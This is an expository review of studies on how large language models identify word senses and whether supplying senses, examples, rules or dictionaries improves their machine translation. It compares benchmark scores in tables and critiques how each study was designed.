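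No published experiment seems to combine the two approaches. One could take the vectors for "shot" from a sentence where the clue comes first, such as "The nurse prepared the vaccine and gave him a shot", and patch them into "The barman opened the whiskey and gave him a shot" while a model translates the second sentence into German. If *Gläschen* became *Injektion* and the rest of the translation stayed the same, the vectors for "shot" would have determined the choice. If nothing changed, the model might be taking the sense directly from "whiskey" when it writes the German word.

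## Asking models about word senses directly

Researchers can also ask a model what a word means in a sentence, without translation. A model that has identified the sense can answer correctly even if it doesn't know the right foreign word. In standard word-sense disambiguation, the model picks a definition from a dictionary's list. Other tasks have it write its own definition or judge whether a word has the same sense in two sentences.

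### Picking a definition from a list

In *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?*, Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues (2025) asked 16 LLMs to choose among WordNet definitions. One item is "I heard parts of the building above my head cracking", with four definitions of "building" to choose from: a structure with a roof and walls, the act of constructing something, the construction and repair business, and the people inside a building.

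The main test collection has 4,917 items from older WSD competitions, with labels that other researchers had corrected by hand. A smaller set covers 42 subject areas. A hard set contains the items from the main collection that specialised WSD systems had all got wrong. Meconi and colleagues also labelled 1,000 news sentences, because the older tests are public and their answers may be in the models' training data. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for some of the LLMs and for ConSeC, the best specialised system.

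| System | Main collection (4,917 items) | 42 subject areas (370) | Hard cases (476) | New news sentences (5,549) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 76.8 | 45.6 | 84.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.9 | 74.6 | 39.5 | – |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 81.4 | 71.3 | 37.8 | 81.5 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 78.9 | 70.0 | 43.7 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 56.3 | 24.3 | 13.9 | – |
| ConSeC | 83.0 | 56.6 | 7.4 | 82.2 |

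GPT-4o matched ConSeC on the main collection, and both scored far above the 65.2% that a program would get by always choosing the most frequent sense. GPT-4o did slightly better on the new sentences than on the old ones, so memorised answers can't explain its score.

The order of the options affected the scores. WordNet generally lists a word's common senses first, so a model that favours early options gets many items right without using the sentence. When the researchers shuffled the definitions, GPT-4o lost only one point, but the smallest Llama model fell from 56.3% to 40.4%. Scores also varied with the wording of the question. GPT-4o scored between 66.8% and 72.1% across 20 versions of the prompt on a smaller test set, so a difference of a point or two is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

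*RoDEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter measure, and scores were lower. It varied the position of the right answer and counted a word as fully disambiguated only if the model answered correctly under every arrangement. The best of the five models tested, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, met this standard for 58.2% of the words. A model that is right 90% of the time would get five independent questions about a word all right only 59% of the time, so the low figure is compatible with fairly high ordinary accuracy. More worryingly, a quarter of the best model's answers were wrong in cases where it had indicated that it could identify the sense.

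With extra training, an LLM can outperform the specialised systems. Navigli describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a medium-sized open model on WSD examples in several languages. It averaged 84.7% across the languages and about 86.5% in English, better than any earlier system they compared it with. Without this training, the LLMs in the experiment did well but scored below the specialised systems.

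### What the hard cases measure

GPT-4o's low score of 45.6% on the hard cases is partly a result of how researchers chose the items. They kept the items that every specialised system had failed, so ConSeC was bound to do badly. Outside the hard cases, ConSeC leads GPT-4o by 88.5% to 85.0%.

Selecting items this way picks out rare senses and confusing sentences, but also items with a doubtful label or two nearly identical definitions, because systems tend to fail on those too. The 45.6% therefore doesn't measure GPT-4o's accuracy on rare senses.

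### Explaining a word without a list

Meconi and colleagues then tested GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model without giving them a list of senses. For each item, the model wrote a dictionary-style definition, explained the word in its own way, and wrote three new sentences using the word in the same sense. An expert in word meaning judged the answers.

The models did best when they explained a word's sense freely. The expert rated 96% of GPT-4o's explanations as good on the main collection and 97% on the news sentences, where Llama reached 98%. On the 42 subject areas, GPT-4o scored 97% and Llama 84%, but these percentages imply a sample of only 37 items, and so a difference of five words. GPT-4o's dictionary-style definitions were satisfactory for about 90% of the main collection, and its new sentences kept the right sense for 93%.

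Explaining a word is easier than choosing a definition, because an explanation can be correct without distinguishing the intended sense from a closely related one. Some failures also had little to do with word sense. For "a teacher can be compared to one's family doctor", GPT-4o wrote about how important teachers are and did not explain what a teacher is, though it presumably could have.

A model is less able to pass by being vague when it has to write a new sentence using the word in the same sense. GPT-4o failed with "ringers", meaning people who ring church bells, by describing chess grandmasters as "ringers fully immersed in the complexity" of their moves. However, about a third of its answers on the main collection closely followed the pattern of the original sentence, which a model can do by changing a few of the other words.

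### Whether the model or the dictionary is at fault

GPT-4o's explanations were much better than its choices from the list, which suggests that WordNet's fine distinctions caused many of its errors. The hard cases allow a rough check. They make up about a tenth of the main collection, so a random sample of 400 items should include about 39 of them. GPT-4o's explanations fell short for 16 of the 400. Even if all 16 were hard cases, GPT-4o would have explained 23 of the 39 well, or 59%, compared with the 45.6% it got right from the list. Some of the 16 were probably ordinary items, which would make the true figure higher.

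The comparison with a human points the other way. An expert annotator chose definitions for 400 items and got 91.25% right, while GPT-4o got 82.5%. A second expert then sorted the errors into serious ones and borderline ones that came mostly from the fineness of WordNet's senses:

| | Serious errors | Borderline errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25 | 45 | 70 |
| Human expert | 2 | 33 | 35 |

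Most of GPT-4o's errors were borderline, as were nearly all of the human expert's. But GPT-4o made 35 more errors than the expert, and 23 of those were serious. Counting the borderline errors as correct raises GPT-4o's score to 93.75% and the expert's to 99.5%. The dictionary therefore explains most of the errors, but not most of the gap between GPT-4o and the expert.

GPT-4o made a serious error on a sentence in which a stranger "started to cross the street". It chose the definition of "start" that means to jump in surprise. A bilingual reader would notice that mistake in almost any translation.

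Some fine distinctions also matter to a translator. In a sentence about legal challenges to a particular law, GPT-4o defined "law" as a system of rules. German uses *Recht* for the system and *Gesetz* for a single law, so a translator with the same misunderstanding would wrongly write *Recht*. In other cases, both definitions lead to the same translation. WordNet scores don't distinguish errors that would change the translation from those that wouldn't.

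*Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) describes a task in which models write or choose definitions from BabelNet. In most cases, models had higher error rates on words with more listed meanings. This could be because the meanings are closer together, because there are more wrong options, or because the models know less about the rarer meanings.

### Replacing the word with an invented one

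*Leveraging Large Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation* (Yae, Skelly and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment that tested seven LLMs on three tasks. Navigli reports that GPT-4 scored highest at choosing a sense from a list (about 70%) and at judging whether a suggested sense was correct (nearly 77%). In the remaining task, the researchers tried to remove what a model already knows about the ambiguous word by replacing it with an invented one, while keeping the original senses as options. For example, a model might read "He drank a *blick* of whiskey" and choose among the definitions of "shot".

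GPT-4's accuracy fell to about 56%, and the smaller models scored below 40%, not much better than guessing. Navigli concludes that the models relied partly on learned information about the word, including which of its senses are common.

I think this is right, but the reliance is not necessarily a fault. An invented word, unlike "pen" in the odds calculation, has no prior odds, so even an ideal reader would do worse when the context is weak. The 56% is better seen as a rough measure of how much GPT-4 could infer from the context alone. The figure also comes from old models and from a study that, according to Meconi and colleagues, had only about 800 test items. In their experiments with redefined Mandarin nouns, Wu and colleagues gave the new meaning in the prompt, so the results don't show whether newer models are better at inferring one.

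### Judging whether two uses have the same sense

The Word-in-Context task (WiC) does not use a dictionary. A model reads two sentences containing the same word and decides whether the word has the same meaning in both. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy, and early LLMs such as GPT-3 scored close to that.

In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) suspected that the models often understood both sentences but didn't know how finely to divide the meanings. For example, "club" could mean a sports club in one sentence and a decision-making body in the other. A person might call both organised groups and answer "same", while a model answers "different".

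This was tested on six open models, with and without a list of the word's possible senses. One dataset had 2,798 sentence pairs for 20 words with a few broad senses each, such as "crane" and "spring". The other had 1,185 pairs based on WordNet's finer senses. The table gives the average accuracy of the six models.

| Dataset and instruction | No senses listed | Senses listed |
|---|---|---|
| Broad senses, answer only | 74.9% | 81.0% |
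| Broad senses, explain first | 78.5% | 84.9% |
| Fine senses, answer only | 67.7% | 71.9% |
| Fine senses, explain first | 66.8% | 71.4% |

Listing the senses helped in every setting. Half of the pairs in the broad dataset use the same sense, but without a list or an explanation, the models answered "different" 69% of the time and recognised only 56% of the pairs that shared a sense. With both, they recognised 74%. They were right about 94% of the pairs with different senses in both cases, so the improvement came from splitting meanings less often. But a list also tells a model what the senses are, so the gain doesn't come only from knowing how finely to divide them.

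The models averaged 92.7% when they chose a broad sense for a single sentence and 84.9% when they judged pairs under the same conditions. Zhou and colleagues take this gap as a sign that comparing two uses is difficult in itself. But part of the gap arises because judging a pair usually requires getting two senses right. When the models chose the two senses separately and a program compared the choices, the average was 89.1%. Most of the difference between this score and the 84.9% for direct judgments came from the smaller Mistral model, which rose from 61.5% to 82.3%. The other five models gained about one point on average.

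Zhou and colleagues also had people review a sample of the models' errors. The reviewers judged the model correct in 76 of 140 fine-sense "errors" and 39 of 120 broad-sense ones. They attributed 19 of the fine-sense errors and 54 of the broad-sense errors to misreading the word. The fine-sense scores therefore reflect where dictionaries divide senses as much as they reflect the models' ability, while the broad-sense errors are more often real misunderstandings. The reviewers saw the models' explanations before judging them, which may have made some doubtful answers look reasonable.

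The models' tendency to split meanings is almost the reverse of disambiguation bias in translation, where systems treat a rare sense as a common one. A model that wrongly separates two uses of "club" may still translate both correctly, since one foreign word can cover both. WiC accuracy therefore poorly predicts how often a model will mistranslate.

### False friends

Words can also be ambiguous between languages. The false friend *pagi*, for example, means "morning" in Indonesian and "stingray" in Tagalog. In *Thank You, Stingray*, Cahyawijaya, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used such words to build StingrayBench, which covers Indonesian–Malay, Indonesian–Tagalog, Chinese–Japanese and English–German.

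The word *pagi* means "morning" in Indonesian and "stingray" in Tagalog. An Indonesian speaker used it in a sentence meaning "This morning, I feel so happy". A Tagalog speaker translated the sentence and then replaced the Tagalog word for morning with *pagi*, which produced a sentence about today's stingray. In one task, models had to say which sentence made more sense, or whether both did. In another, they judged whether a sentence used the word correctly. The benchmark has 446 items with false friends and 259 with true cognates, here meaning words that look alike and have the same meaning.

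Many of the larger models scored above 90% on the true cognates, but most models scored close to chance on the false friends. Models generally did best on English–German. Indonesian–Malay was especially hard, and larger models were no better at it, perhaps because the two languages are so similar.

The high scores on true cognates are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem. Both sentences in those items are correct, so a model that approved every sentence would score 100% on them and do badly on the false friends. The models failed to reject the stingray sentence, but the results don't show whether they misunderstood *pagi*, failed to notice which language they were reading, or were just inclined to approve. A translator normally knows which language the source text is in, so some of these failures might not occur in translation. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-4o mini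 was among the strongest.

### English meanings in other languages

*Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs* (Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag, 2026) looks for cases where models attach English senses to foreign words. English "tie" can mean a necktie or something used to fasten things, but French *cravate* means a necktie. In one example, a model gives *cravate* the broader English meaning and writes a French sentence in which a man uses a necktie to pull a horse's saddle.

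In one study, GPT-4o translated 100 English words with many senses into nine languages. Sixteen models then had to give five meanings of each translated word, with examples. Another LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared each meaning with a dictionary of the word's language. The "spilling rate" is the share of meanings that Gemini rejected.

Averaged over the nine languages, the rate ranged from 41% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 20% for Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter open model. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged about 23%, and Grok 3 and o3-mini about 21%. Every model did unusually badly in Spanish, with rates of 33% to 47%, while French, Italian and Portuguese averaged about 20%. The researchers suggest that gaps in their Spanish dictionary may be one reason.

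A rate of 20% means one of the five meanings was wrong. But the test requires five meanings even if the word has only two or three, so a model that follows the instruction has to invent some. The rates are useful for comparing models, as Badanin and colleagues intended, but they don't measure how often a model misunderstands a foreign word in a sentence. The judge also agreed with native speakers only 77% of the time.

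To test whether the wrong meanings came from English, the researchers translated the Llama models' rejected meanings and checked them against an English dictionary. About 70% were valid meanings of the English word. This supports the idea that English influenced the models' answers, but the original words were among the most ambiguous in English, so even a loosely related invented meaning had a fair chance of matching one of their many senses.

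### The case for keeping WSD tests

Navigli describes the argument that WSD is obsolete before rejecting part of it. Older translation systems could use a separate component to label each word's sense. LLMs translate, summarise and answer questions without one, and they resolve most ambiguous words while doing so. On this view, WSD has become part of general language ability, so nobody needs to build separate components for it any more.

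He accepts that such components may disappear but argues that the tests should stay. Models still do worse on rare senses, on specialised subjects and in languages other than English, and general scores can hide these weaknesses. He proposes using WSD as a diagnostic that covers more languages and reports results for rare senses and specialised subjects separately. Models would explain or paraphrase words as well as choose definitions. Comparing their scores with those of human experts would show how much they could still improve.

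The distinction between components and tests answers the argument for obsolescence well. Even if a system can handle ambiguity without a dictionary, a dictionary can still help people find out where the system fails. His case for the traditional test is weaker, because WordNet's fine-grained senses produce many disputed errors, and DiBiMT already measures which sense a translation expresses without making the system choose a definition. I would keep definition tests mainly for finding the cause of a wrong translation.

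His evidence also needs updating, because it comes largely from models released by the end of 2024, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The newest closed models in any of the studies described here date from the first half of 2025, and Badanin and colleagues tested those only on isolated words. If current models matched experts on rare senses and specialised subjects, the diagnostic would reveal few remaining weaknesses in English.

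### Explaining and translating the same word

No published study seems to compare, for each ambiguous word, a model's explanation of the word in a sentence with the same model's translation of that sentence. Navigli comes closest by setting GPT-4o's results on choosing definitions beside GPT-4's score of roughly 70% on DiBiMT, but the models, words and scoring methods differ.

*Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing* (2025) reports a related comparison for single words. The researchers tested whether a model knew the meanings of two similar-looking words from different languages, then compared this with its ability to tell the words apart. The results suggested that the models relied mainly on spelling, even though they could have used the meanings. A model may therefore know what a word means without using that knowledge in another task.

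It would be easy to use DiBiMT to compare a model's explanations and translations of the same words. Suppose a model explained 96% of the focus words correctly but translated only 71% correctly. (These are the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4, respectively, on different tests, used only as an illustration.) At least 25% of the words would then have a correct explanation and a wrong translation.

Such a mismatch could have several causes. For "The ship will call in Honolulu tomorrow", a model might explain that the ship will stop at the port but translate "call" into Italian as *chiamare*, which means to name or to telephone. The model may not have learned the Italian verb for calling at a port. Researchers could check by asking it to translate "The ship will stop briefly at the port of Honolulu tomorrow". If that translation is correct, the model more likely failed to apply the right sense of "call"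 when translating. The question about "call" may also have helped the model identify the right sense by singling out the word.

A correct translation with a wrong explanation would be harder to interpret than the reverse. The model might have learned a phrase and its usual translation without identifying the sense, or it might have used the right sense and then described it badly. The explanation is more text the model produces, not a record of how it chose the translation.

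The two questions would have to go into separate conversations. Otherwise, the model's explanation would be in its context while it translated and could change the result.

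## Whether translations improve when the sense is supplied

Explaining an ambiguous word to a model can change how the model translates it, and several groups of researchers have done this. Suppose a model translates "call" as *chiamare* in a sentence about a ship that will "call in Honolulu", and a researcher then tells it that "call" here means a short stop at a port. If the model now writes *fare scalo*, it could already produce the right Italian but had not identified the sense, or had given it too little weight, for example by ranking a good translation below a bad one. If it still writes *chiamare*, it may lack the Italian expression or be unable to build a sentence around it.

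In practice, a hint often supplies more than the sense. These are four things a researcher could add to a prompt for translating "He poured a shot of whiskey" into German:

| Addition to the prompt | Warns that "shot" is difficult | Gives the intended sense | Gives a German word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take care with "shot" | Yes | No | No |
| "Shot" can mean a small drink or an injection | Yes | No, only the options | No |
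| "Shot" here means a small drink | Yes | Yes | No |
| Translate "shot" as *Gläschen* | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the last addition corrects the translation, the system may only have copied the word. If the third corrects it, the warning alone might have been enough. The most useful experiments therefore compare different hints with one another, not just a hint with no hint.

### A separate WSD program in statistical systems

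Statistical systems, which dominated machine translation before neural ones, built sentences from words and short phrases found in translated texts. They used a simple language model to favour word sequences common in the target language. These systems looked at only a few neighbouring words, so a word-sense disambiguation program that used more of the sentence seemed likely to help.

Carpuat and Wu (2005), in *Word Sense Disambiguation vs. Statistical Machine Translation*, tested whether supplying the sense improves translation from Chinese to English. Their WSD program, based on the top scorer in a competition on 20 ambiguous Chinese words, chose a sense for each word, and the translation system then had to use an English word listed for that sense. This lowered the BLEU score on 175 sentences from 13.1 to 12.4. The score was 12.3 when they added more English words for each sense, and 12.5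 when they let the system finish its translation and then swapped in the WSD program's word.

The WSD program made mistakes, and Carpuat and Wu couldn't replace its choices with correct senses because no collection of texts had both sense labels and several human translations. But even its correct choices often lowered the score. For the Chinese word *chongji*, the program sometimes correctly chose "impact" where the translation system chose "shock". "Impact" rarely appeared in suitable phrases in the system's training data, so even with the right word the system produced "against Japan for peace constitution impact".

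Two years later, Carpuat and Wu (2007), in *Improving Statistical Machine Translation using Word Sense Disambiguation*, reported a gain after changing how the two programs worked together. They dropped the dictionary's senses and had the WSD program choose among the English phrases that the translation system already used. It learned from the same translated texts as the system, instead of from about 37 labelled examples per word, and it covered every phrase, including ones with articles and punctuation. Its choice also no longer overruled the system. Instead, its probability became one part of the total score:

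score = a × log P(phrase translation) + b × log P(language model) + c × log P(WSD)

The weights a, b and c set how much each part counts. In an invented example, all the weights are 1, and "shock" and "impact" are equally probable as phrase translations. The language model gives the sentence with "shock" a probability of 0.010 and the one with "impact" 0.002. If the WSD program gives "shock" 0.3 and "impact" 0.7, the products are 0.0030 for "shock" and 0.0014 for "impact", so the system chooses "shock". If the WSD program gives "shock" 0.05 and "impact" 0.95, the products are 0.0005 and 0.0019, so the system chooses "impact". The 2005 method would have chosen "impact" both times.

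BLEU rose by 0.2 to 1.1 points on three sets of travel conversations and by 0.5 points on a larger set of news sentences. Seven other automatic measures improved on all four sets. In the same year, *Word Sense Disambiguation Improves Statistical Machine Translation* (Chan, Ng and Chiang, 2007) also reported a statistically significant improvement after a WSD program was added to Hiero, a different statistical system.

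After these changes, a "sense" in Carpuat and Wu's system was a possible English translation, so two synonyms could count as different senses. They still regarded the task as WSD because the program used the same kinds of contextual evidence as before. The gain is good evidence that the old systems looked at too little context, but it doesn't show that a translation system benefits from a dictionary's list of senses.

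### Sense vectors in a neural system

Neural systems already read the whole sentence, so a WSD program has less to add. *Integrating Weakly Supervised Word Sense Disambiguation into Neural Machine Translation* (Pu, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) still reported gains with a type of network older than the Transformer. The researchers grouped the occurrences of each ambiguous English noun or verb by the words around them, starting from WordNet definitions. Each group stood for a sense and had its own vector, which they attached to the word's ordinary vector before the system read the sentence.

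The table shows BLEU scores for translation from English, with 500,000 training sentences per language, and how much each way of adding senses changed them.

| | French | German | Chinese | Spanish | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added senses | 34.60 | 25.80 | 27.07 | 44.09 | 24.79 |
| Only the most likely sense | −0.08 | +0.04 | −0.14 | +0.05 | −0.08 |
| Weighted mixture of senses, without the groups | +0.72 | +0.70 | +0.49 | +0.84 | +0.57 |
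| Weighted mixture, starting from the groups | +1.18 | +0.94 | +0.77 | +1.09 | +0.86 |

Passing on only the most likely sense made almost no difference. Passing on a mixture of senses worked better, probably because the system could recover when the first choice was wrong. But about two thirds of the best version's gain also appeared in the version that started without the groups and learned its sense vectors during translation training. The best version also had the advantage of starting with word vectors from a much larger collection of text. The separate WSD step may therefore account for only a small part of the improvement.

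Translations of ambiguous words improved. In French, the best version matched the human translator's word in 17,145 places where the ordinary system didn't, and failed to match it in 10,551 places where the ordinary system did, a net gain of 2.5% of all the ambiguous nouns and verbs. One evaluator compared French translations of "deal", "face", "mark" and "subject" where the two systems differed, and on average judged the new version better in 40% of cases and worse in 10%. For example, in a passage about dealing with high-risk products at a port, the ordinary system translated "deal" as *remédier* (to remedy), while the new one wrote *traiter* (to handle).

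Pu and colleagues also ran the test that had been impossible in 2005, giving a statistical system the correct senses. BLEU rose by 1.0 point for Chinese and 1.3 for German, compared with 0.3 and 0.5 when their program chose the senses. Identifying senses better would have helped that system, though not dramatically. The method is less promising for rare senses, because the program discarded any group with fewer than ten occurrences.

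### Example sentences with the same sense

A prompt can give an LLM information about a word's sense without any change to the network. Iyer, Chen and Birch (2023), in *Towards Effective Disambiguation for Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, did this with example translations. For each DiBiMT sentence, the WSD program ESCHER labelled the senses of the words. Another program took the word with the most senses and searched about 1.8 million sentences from the European Parliament for ones that used it in the same sense. The prompt contained one, three or five of these sentences with their translations. For comparison, the researchers also tried prompts with randomly chosen sentences and their translations.

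These are the DiBiMT accuracies with five examples:

| Model | Spanish, random | Spanish, same sense | Italian, random | Italian, same sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 56.3% | 54.5% | 48.7% | 52.2% |
| LLaMA, 65 billion | 60.8% | 63.7% | 63.5% | 65.3% |
| BLOOM, 176 billion | 65.5% | 68.2% | 46.0% | 50.0% |
| BLOOMZ, 176 billion | 68.6% | 71.3% | 49.2% | 50.5% |

Same-sense examples helped in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by two to four points. The smallest model got worse in Spanish. With only one example, the gain was below 1.2 points in six of the eight comparisons, including two in which translations got worse.

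ESCHER gets about a third of DiBiMT's sentences wrong, so many examples may have shown the wrong sense, and a more accurate program would probably have helped more. However, the random examples came from a different collection of texts, which could explain part of the difference. A good example also contains the target word, so if the model had never learned the Spanish word for a sense, it could copy it from the example. In that case, the improvement would not show that the model had misread the English.

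Iyer and colleagues also fine-tuned smaller models on up to 100,000 sentence pairs chosen for rare senses or words with many senses. Alpaca, an instruction-following version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, rose from 49.8% to 63.3% in Spanish and from 45.2% to 59.6% in Italian. The 7-billion-parameter BLOOM gained 2 points in Spanish and 9 in Italian, while BLOOMZ lost about half a point in Spanish and one point in Italian. BLOOMZ gained in both languages in a second set of results, but for those the researchers picked the version of each model that scored highest on DiBiMT itself.

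Alpaca's general translation scores also rose, so its large gain may reflect better translation overall. The researchers didn't train a comparison model on the same number of ordinary sentences, so the gain doesn't show that ambiguous sentences are especially good training material.

### Rules for choosing among target words

Barua and colleagues studied words that have several more specific translations in other languages, and gave models written rules on how the translations differ. For "art" in Japanese, one rule defines *bijutsu* as fine and visual arts such as painting, and another defines *geijutsu* as also covering music, literature and performance. The model still has to apply these rules to each sentence and work out, for example, that *geijutsu* is the better choice for "the art of improvisation".

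The models read an English sentence, explained their reasoning and picked a translation from a list. Every prompt, with or without rules, named the English word and listed its possible translations, so the benefit of the rules can't come from a warning that the word is difficult. This is a better control than most of these experiments have.

Without rules, GPT-4 was right 67% to 85% of the time, depending on the language. The smaller models, Llama 3 and Gemma 1.1, did worse in seven of the nine languages than a program that always chose the most common translation. With rules written by GPT-4, the smaller models' accuracy rose by up to 23 percentage points, and in several languages these models came close to GPT-4 or passed it. The smaller models could therefore often apply a distinction once they had a rule explaining it. They had lacked knowledge of the target words more than understanding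 of the English.

Rules that a model wrote itself also helped in nearly all languages. Before writing them, the model was given up to 50 English sentences for each target word, taken from translated texts, so the rules did not rely only on knowledge it already had.

Even with rules, no model matched native speakers. Barua and colleagues suggest the rules leave out some of the circumstances that affect the choice of word. But the comparison favours the speakers, because the test includes only sentences where most of them had chosen the original translator's word.

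### All the senses or only the right one

In *Exploiting Word Sense Disambiguation in Large Language Models for Machine Translation*, Tran, Dabre and colleagues (2025) compared two hints on 600 Korean sentences, each with an ambiguous word, using five LLMs that are weaker in Korean than in English. The Korean word *yeongi*, for example, can mean smoke, delay or acting. One prompt listed all three English words, and another gave only the one that a separate program had selected as correct.

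That program was a language model trained only on Korean. It read the sentence followed by "*yeongi* means" and each dictionary definition in turn, then chose the definition with the lowest perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each piece of the definition)

A low perplexity means the definition is an unsurprising continuation. This method chose correctly for 92% of the 300 sentences with sense labels. Because one model identified the sense and another wrote the English, the experiment separated the two abilities fairly cleanly.

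The table gives chrF++ scores for prompts with one example translation and the hint in ordinary words.

| Model | No hint | All senses | Predicted sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 31.7 | 34.6 | 34.8 |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 33.2 | 35.6 | 36.4 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 22.6 | 28.8 | 30.4 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 42.5 | 45.1 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 44.1 | 46.9 | 47.1 |
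| Average | 34.8 | 38.2 | 38.9 |

Listing all the senses produced more than four fifths of the average gain, although the list doesn't show which sense is right. The models apparently benefited most from seeing the English words, from the warning, or from both. Telling them which sense to use added only 0.7 points. On the 300 labelled sentences, replacing the predicted senses with correct ones added another 0.4 points. Changing one word usually has a small effect on a sentence's chrF++ score, so the smaller Llama 2's gain of nearly eight points may be partly because the hint helped it translate the rest of the sentence.

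The form of the hint mattered for the smallest model. When Tran and colleagues put the senses between tags after the Korean word, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma did worse with all the senses than with no hint. When the prompt included three example translations, even the correct sense in tags lowered its score, from 32.3 to 31.3 on the labelled sentences. The larger models handled both forms about equally well.

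None of the prompts just warned the model about *yeongi*, and none deliberately gave the wrong sense. Giving a wrong sense would be a useful check because, in the experiments with redefined Mandarin nouns, most models often used a supplied meaning even when told to ignore it.

### A correct dictionary and a random one

*Findings of the WMT25 Terminology Translation Task* (Semenov, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with a control for the help a system gets from being given part of the correct translation. Teams translated the same texts three times: without a dictionary, with the correct translations of technical terms, and with translations of random words from the text. The random entries were also correct, as they were taken from the human translation. For one sentence about software, the technical dictionary gave *Verbrauchsmodell* for "consumption model", and the random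 one gave *aufnehmen* for "include" and *möchten* for "want".

The main test used help pages from the software company SAP, translated from English into German, Russian and Spanish. Each sentence usually came with one or two dictionary entries. The table gives average chrF++ scores for some of the systems.

| System | No dictionary | Random words | Correct terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-term-guide | 63.6 | 68.1 | 71.0 |
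| duterm | 61.6 | 66.4 | 70.1 |
| Erlendur | 62.6 | 66.4 | 69.3 |
| LC-primary | 57.5 | 61.0 | 61.4 |
| ContexTerm | 45.7 | 48.2 | 48.5 |

Random words from the human translation produced about 60% of the gain from correct terms for the leading system, and about 90% for the two weakest systems in the table. Much of the improvement in overall score therefore came from seeing any part of that translation. The correct dictionary had a clearer effect on the terms themselves, since o3-term-guide used 99% of the required terms with it and 49% with random words. But the dictionary contained those terms, so this mostly shows that the system could copy them and fit them into a sentence.

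Semenov and colleagues conclude that a dictionary always helps, but in their results a system called BIT scored 66.5 without one and 63.7 with the correct one. Its German and Russian scores are the same with random words as with no dictionary, and it used about 97% of the correct terms even when given the random ones. The team may have mixed up its files.

In a second test, systems translated long financial reports between English and Chinese, with dictionaries of up to 1,000 entries. Random words had a smaller effect here, from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 2.4. Correct terms raised every system's score by 1.8 to 5.9 points, but the systems used only 55% to 84% of the required terms, even though the dictionaries contained them.

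### Hints that models write for themselves

A prompt can also give evidence about a word's sense without naming any word. In a law, "system" is often translated into Chinese as *tixi*, meaning a framework, rather than the more literal *xitong*. *DMDTEval* (Man, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether telling a model the subject area of a sentence helps. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 translated ambiguous English words correctly into Chinese, averaged over education, law, news, science and spoken language.

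| Basic prompt | Added information | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate directly | Subject area of the sentence | 41.5% | 44.6% |
| Translate directly | Subject area of each word | 41.5% | 39.1% |
| Read, then translate | Subject area of the sentence | 45.6% | 46.5% |
| Read, then translate | The model names the subject area itself | 45.6% | 36.7% |
| Translate after five examples | Subject areas of the examples | 42.1% | 38.5% |
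| Translate, then revise | Subject area of the sentence | 43.4% | 44.2% |

Naming the sentence's subject area raised average accuracy by 3.1 points and helped most in science, where direct translation improved by 7.1 points. Telling the model to read the sentence before translating it raised average accuracy by 4.1 points, even though this instruction contains no information about any word. A gain of this size after a change of prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model used the added information.

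Accuracy fell by almost nine points when the model had to identify the subject area itself. A wrong guess could lead it to choose the wrong sense, though some of the errors are debatable. Man and colleagues count *chuanbo* (spread) as a mistake in a headline about "suicide contagion" on Wall Street, but "contagion" does mean spreading. When the model revised its translation using the subject area, general quality, measured by BLEU, rose by 4.2 points, but accuracy on ambiguous words rose by only 0.8. Most of the improvement in quality therefore probably came from something other than disambiguation, although Man and colleagues credit disambiguation for it.

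In the Last Translation Benchmark, too, models gained far more from reading other people's rules than from writing their own. Models that reason before they answer can write such hints without being told to. If reasoning reliably settled the sense, supplying it would add little. Two entries in the WMT25 task seem to have used such models, and both still gained from the correct dictionary on the SAP pages. o3-term-guide, apparently based on OpenAI's o3, gained 7.4 points, and MeGuMa, which combined several models, gained 8.3. Entries built on models without this kind of reasoning gained about as much, with 8.5 points for duterm and 6.7 for Erlendur. However, SAP has its own preferred terms, and a model can understand an English term perfectly without knowing which German one the company uses.
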